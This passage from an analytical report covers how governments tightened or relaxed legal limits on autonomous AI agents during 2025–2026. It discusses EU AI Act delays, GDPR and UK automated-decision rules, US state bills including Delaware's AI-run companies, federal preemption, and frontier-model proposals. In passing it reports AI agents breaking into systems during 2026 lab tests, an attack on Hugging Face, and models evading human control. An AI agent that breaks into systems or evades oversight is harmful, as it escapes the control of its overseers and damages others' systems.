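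A law could similarly use banks to control agents that spend money. It could require banks to enforce a daily limit on each agent's payments, block transfers above a set sum to new accounts, and suspend an agent after a certain number of payments until a named employee restarts it. Splitting an agent into smaller programs would not evade these limits. But a bank could not stop an agent from rejecting a job applicant or deleting a florist's folder, because neither action involves a payment. Legislators could also borrow from the truck bill by limiting how many agents one person may supervise and for how many hours.

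## Whether governments keep such limits in place

A limit on AI agents also has to last through changes of government and pressure from companies and rival countries to relax it. The record so far is short, but governments have both tightened and loosened such limits.

### Sixteen more months in Europe

The EU AI Act's oversight duties were due to apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) explains that the Commission wanted the duties to begin some time after technical standards were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, chose fixed dates instead, and set 2 December 2027 for the listed uses.

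| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The change came into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have begun.

The official reasons for postponing the law were practical, and one was that governments had failed to prepare for it. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that standards and national authorities were late, which would have made compliance much more expensive. In *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, Armangau quotes the head of the TIC Council, which represents the companies that assess compliance, as saying that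 many member states had missed an August 2025 deadline to name their authorities.

Competition was the other reason. In EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, which announced the Council's decision, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called it a decisive step towards "a more competitive European Union". CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay but wanted bolder changes. The European consumer organisation BEUC called the proposal deregulation that almost exclusively benefited Big Tech, and Finance Watch warned that a biased model could deny people loans without their knowledge. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues instead that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the delay merely gave Brussels more time.

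The final vote in Parliament was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the Greens voted for the law by 35 to 2, while 31 of the 41 members of the Left who voted opposed it. The vote is a poor measure of support for the delay because the same law banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links that ban to a scandal over the chatbot Grok. Some members may have accepted a delay they disliked to get the ban.

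### What the Omnibus left in place

The Omnibus left the duty of human oversight itself in place. An independent guide to the changes, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists 11 amendments, none of which changes what an overseer must be able to do. The Omnibus did soften a related duty that already applied. Companies no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. They must now only take measures to support that understanding.

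An exemption for older systems could matter more than the delay. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems with a listed use that are on the market before 2 December 2027 must meet the high-risk requirements only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. According to the preamble, a developer that has lawfully sold one unit of a system can keep selling others of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same.

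A developer could therefore release a CV-screening agent in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years without building in the oversight that Article 14 requires. The developer would have to keep the design largely unchanged, which is hard because developers in this market replace the underlying model every few months. A regulator could reasonably treat a new model that ranks applicants differently as a significant change. If regulators accepted such replacements as routine maintenance, the exemption could cover a large share of the agents in use.

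The Omnibus also strengthened enforcement. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now has exclusive responsibility for most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model. That would include an agent that OpenAI or Anthropic sold for recruitment. The office can inspect companies and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. A single well-funded office may be more willing than 27 national ones to tell a large developer that nobody can effectively oversee its agent. However, it cannot do so under the high-risk rules until they apply.

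### Liability and automated decisions

The European Commission dropped another measure, the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022. The directive would have helped people who sued over harm from AI under national fault-based law. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

The directive would have applied to agents in use and put some pressure on deployers, whom the revised Product Liability Directive mostly leaves out. If a company had failed to monitor a high-risk system as its instructions required, a court could have presumed that the failure caused the system's harmful output, which would have given companies a financial reason to have a person monitor such systems. The directive would have helped the florist with the deleted folder less, because an invoice agent is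 not high-risk. She would have had to prove the hotel's fault, and the court would have presumed the causal link only if it considered that link excessively difficult to prove.

The Commission also proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR, so that a company could treat automating a decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change would directly expand what agents may do alone, for example in deciding loan applications.

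Governments resisted the Commission's proposal. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council compromise that appeared to remove the changes to Article 22. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained in June that the Council was likely to deliver less data protection reform than the Commission had proposed. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the Council agreed its position on 21 October and that Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The two must then negotiate a final text, so the existing rule still applies.

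Britain has gone further by replacing the version of Article 22 it kept after leaving the EU. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules have applied since February 2026, a company may let software make most significant decisions about people without human involvement. The company must tell those people about the decision and offer the same safeguards as under the GDPR's contract exception, including human intervention on request. The old restriction remains for decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health records.

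Under the Act, an employer in Manchester may now let an agent reject applicants overnight, and a recruiter needs to review only the cases of those who complain. Many will not complain, because they have little reason to think that a person would decide differently. Of the changes in this period, this one most clearly relaxed a limit on autonomy that was already in force, since the EU's high-risk duties had not yet begun.

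### American states

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in May 2024. It covered important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, and let people appeal against unfavourable decisions, with human review where technically feasible. It would therefore have limited deployed agents, but only after they had made a decision. Technology companies objected to the law's cost, and Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations. In August 2025 legislators failed to agree on amendments, so they postponed its start from February to June 2026.

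California's "No Robo Bosses" bill addressed autonomy more directly and would have forbidden employers to rely solely on software when disciplining or firing workers. If an employer relied mainly on software, a person would have had to review its output and gather other evidence. Unions supported the bill and business groups opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, calling its restrictions too broad. He had also vetoed two earlier bills that would have required human drivers in autonomous trucks.

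California's privacy agency, however, had just completed rules for businesses that use software in place of human judgement for significant decisions, including hiring and firing. From January 2027, these businesses must tell people and in many cases let them opt out. A business can avoid these rules by involving a person who understands the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

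Delaware may go furthest in the other direction. The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create an "artificial intelligence company" managed by an AI agent. The bill defines an agent as software that acts "without routine human supervision or intervention", so autonomy would be a condition of using this legal form. The company would have a single owner, which would name one human representative. During a 30-month trial, the owner would have to be a company or similar organisation.

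Delaware's existing law probably prevents an AI agent from starting a limited liability company, though not by design. GovTech reports that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, the secretary of state, thought so because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. Patibanda-Sanchez now argues for a new legal entity for agents, the AIC, with John Nay, whose company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, contend that a ban would fail and that the activity would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. A state senator on Delaware's AI commission argued in Delaware News that the trial would put Delaware "ahead of other states".

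As safeguards, the draft would let officials choose the participants and suspend them, and would require each owner to have the technical ability to shut its agent down. The draft also fills a gap in current liability law by presuming that an agent intended its actions and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. If such a company's agent had deleted the florist's folder, she could sue the company without identifying a careless person. But she could usually recover only what the company owned, because the draft protects the owner unless the owner underfunds the company, commits fraud or wilfully breaks the law. The secretary of state would set the minimum capital, and a low figure would recreate the problem of defendants who cannot pay.

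Delaware's plan has met resistance. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked the state's governor for documents in October. Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) reports that the bill would exempt many of the trial's records from public disclosure, and that nobody had introduced it as of 19 November. While it considers letting agents run companies, Delaware has tightened its law on health care. Morrison Foerster describes an act, in effect since April 2026, that bars AI agents from obtaining licences as nurses or physicians.

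### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage states from passing AI laws.

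A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 is narrower. It would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Under that wording, Illinois could still forbid AI to conduct therapy, and California could still require a physician to decide whether to deny care. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation nevertheless called overriding state law a "generational mistake", because it would stop states from responding to new harms.

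The draft distinguishes between rules about deployment and rules about development, and a rule about agents could be either. If a state required a company to have a person approve large payments, the rule would regulate deployment. If it required developers to build the approval step into every agent, they could argue that it regulated development. States that want their rules to last would be safer putting the duty on deployers.

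### Moves towards tighter control

Several proposals since the summer of 2026 would tighten control, but they mostly concern the companies that build the most powerful models.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it would control |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary; signed in September | Developers' safety teams, audits and internal controls |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation | Release of the most advanced models |
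| Amodei's proposals | A company leader's plan for legislation | Training and testing of models, and their use to build successors |
| US–Chinese statements | No binding text | Military decisions, and human control in general |

President Trump and the companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could cover how laboratories supervise agents during tests, when the break-ins of 2026 happened. The accord does not require customers to supervise agents they have bought.

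The Senate draft would have more force, because the government could block the release of unsafe models. It could use this power to keep a model off the market because it evaded human control. Stan reports that a company could challenge such a decision in court, and that the draft's duty of care would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are leading the talks, and the main dispute is over who would run the safety tests. Once the government allowed a model's release, the reported terms would not limit how long the model could work unsupervised. The draft would also override state AI laws, so it might remove more limits on deployed agents than it added.

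Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed the most detailed controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Among deployed agents, this wait would restrict only those doing AI research inside their own developer. Once it ended, no person would have to approve the agents' work.

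In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In September, the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic could afford expensive testing more easily than a small rival could. But the criticism applies less to the waiting period, which would most affect the companies with the strongest models.

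The United States and China have addressed autonomy itself, though only in general terms. Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that after the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Neither China's account nor Bessent's covers an agent that pays invoices. The two accounts could still weaken the argument that any country limiting its agents will fall behind, but only if each government could check the other's conduct. Finding out whether an officer really considered an agent's advice is much harder than counting missiles.

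### Incidents against competition

The ban on sexual images shows how quickly an incident can change the law. The Grok scandal broke around the beginning of 2026, Parliament and the Council adopted the ban in June, and it took effect on 2 December. The victims were easy to identify, and few companies wanted to defend the product. A ban on one kind of output also doesn't restrict useful agents, whereas an oversight duty raises the cost of almost every system it covers.

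Competition has so far weakened or blocked limits on what deployed agents may do alone faster than incidents involving agents have led to new ones. Within five months of the attack on Hugging Face, the White House had obtained its accord, senators had begun negotiating over blocked releases, and members of Congress had announced new liability bills, but none of this had become binding law by early December 2026. In little more than a year, Britain's relaxed rules and the EU's delay had both taken legal effect, and California's bill on dismissals had failed.

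This is partly because blocking a rule is often easier than making one. Newsom could stop the bill on dismissals with a veto, while the Senate negotiators need a majority in both chambers and the president's signature. The comparison also favours competition because companies had lobbied against AI rules for years before agents broke into anyone's systems. Rules after disasters can take much longer than five months. American regulators took almost 11 years after the Lac-Mégantic derailment to require two people on most freight trains. The lack of a statute on autonomous agents by December 2026 is therefore weak evidence that none will come.
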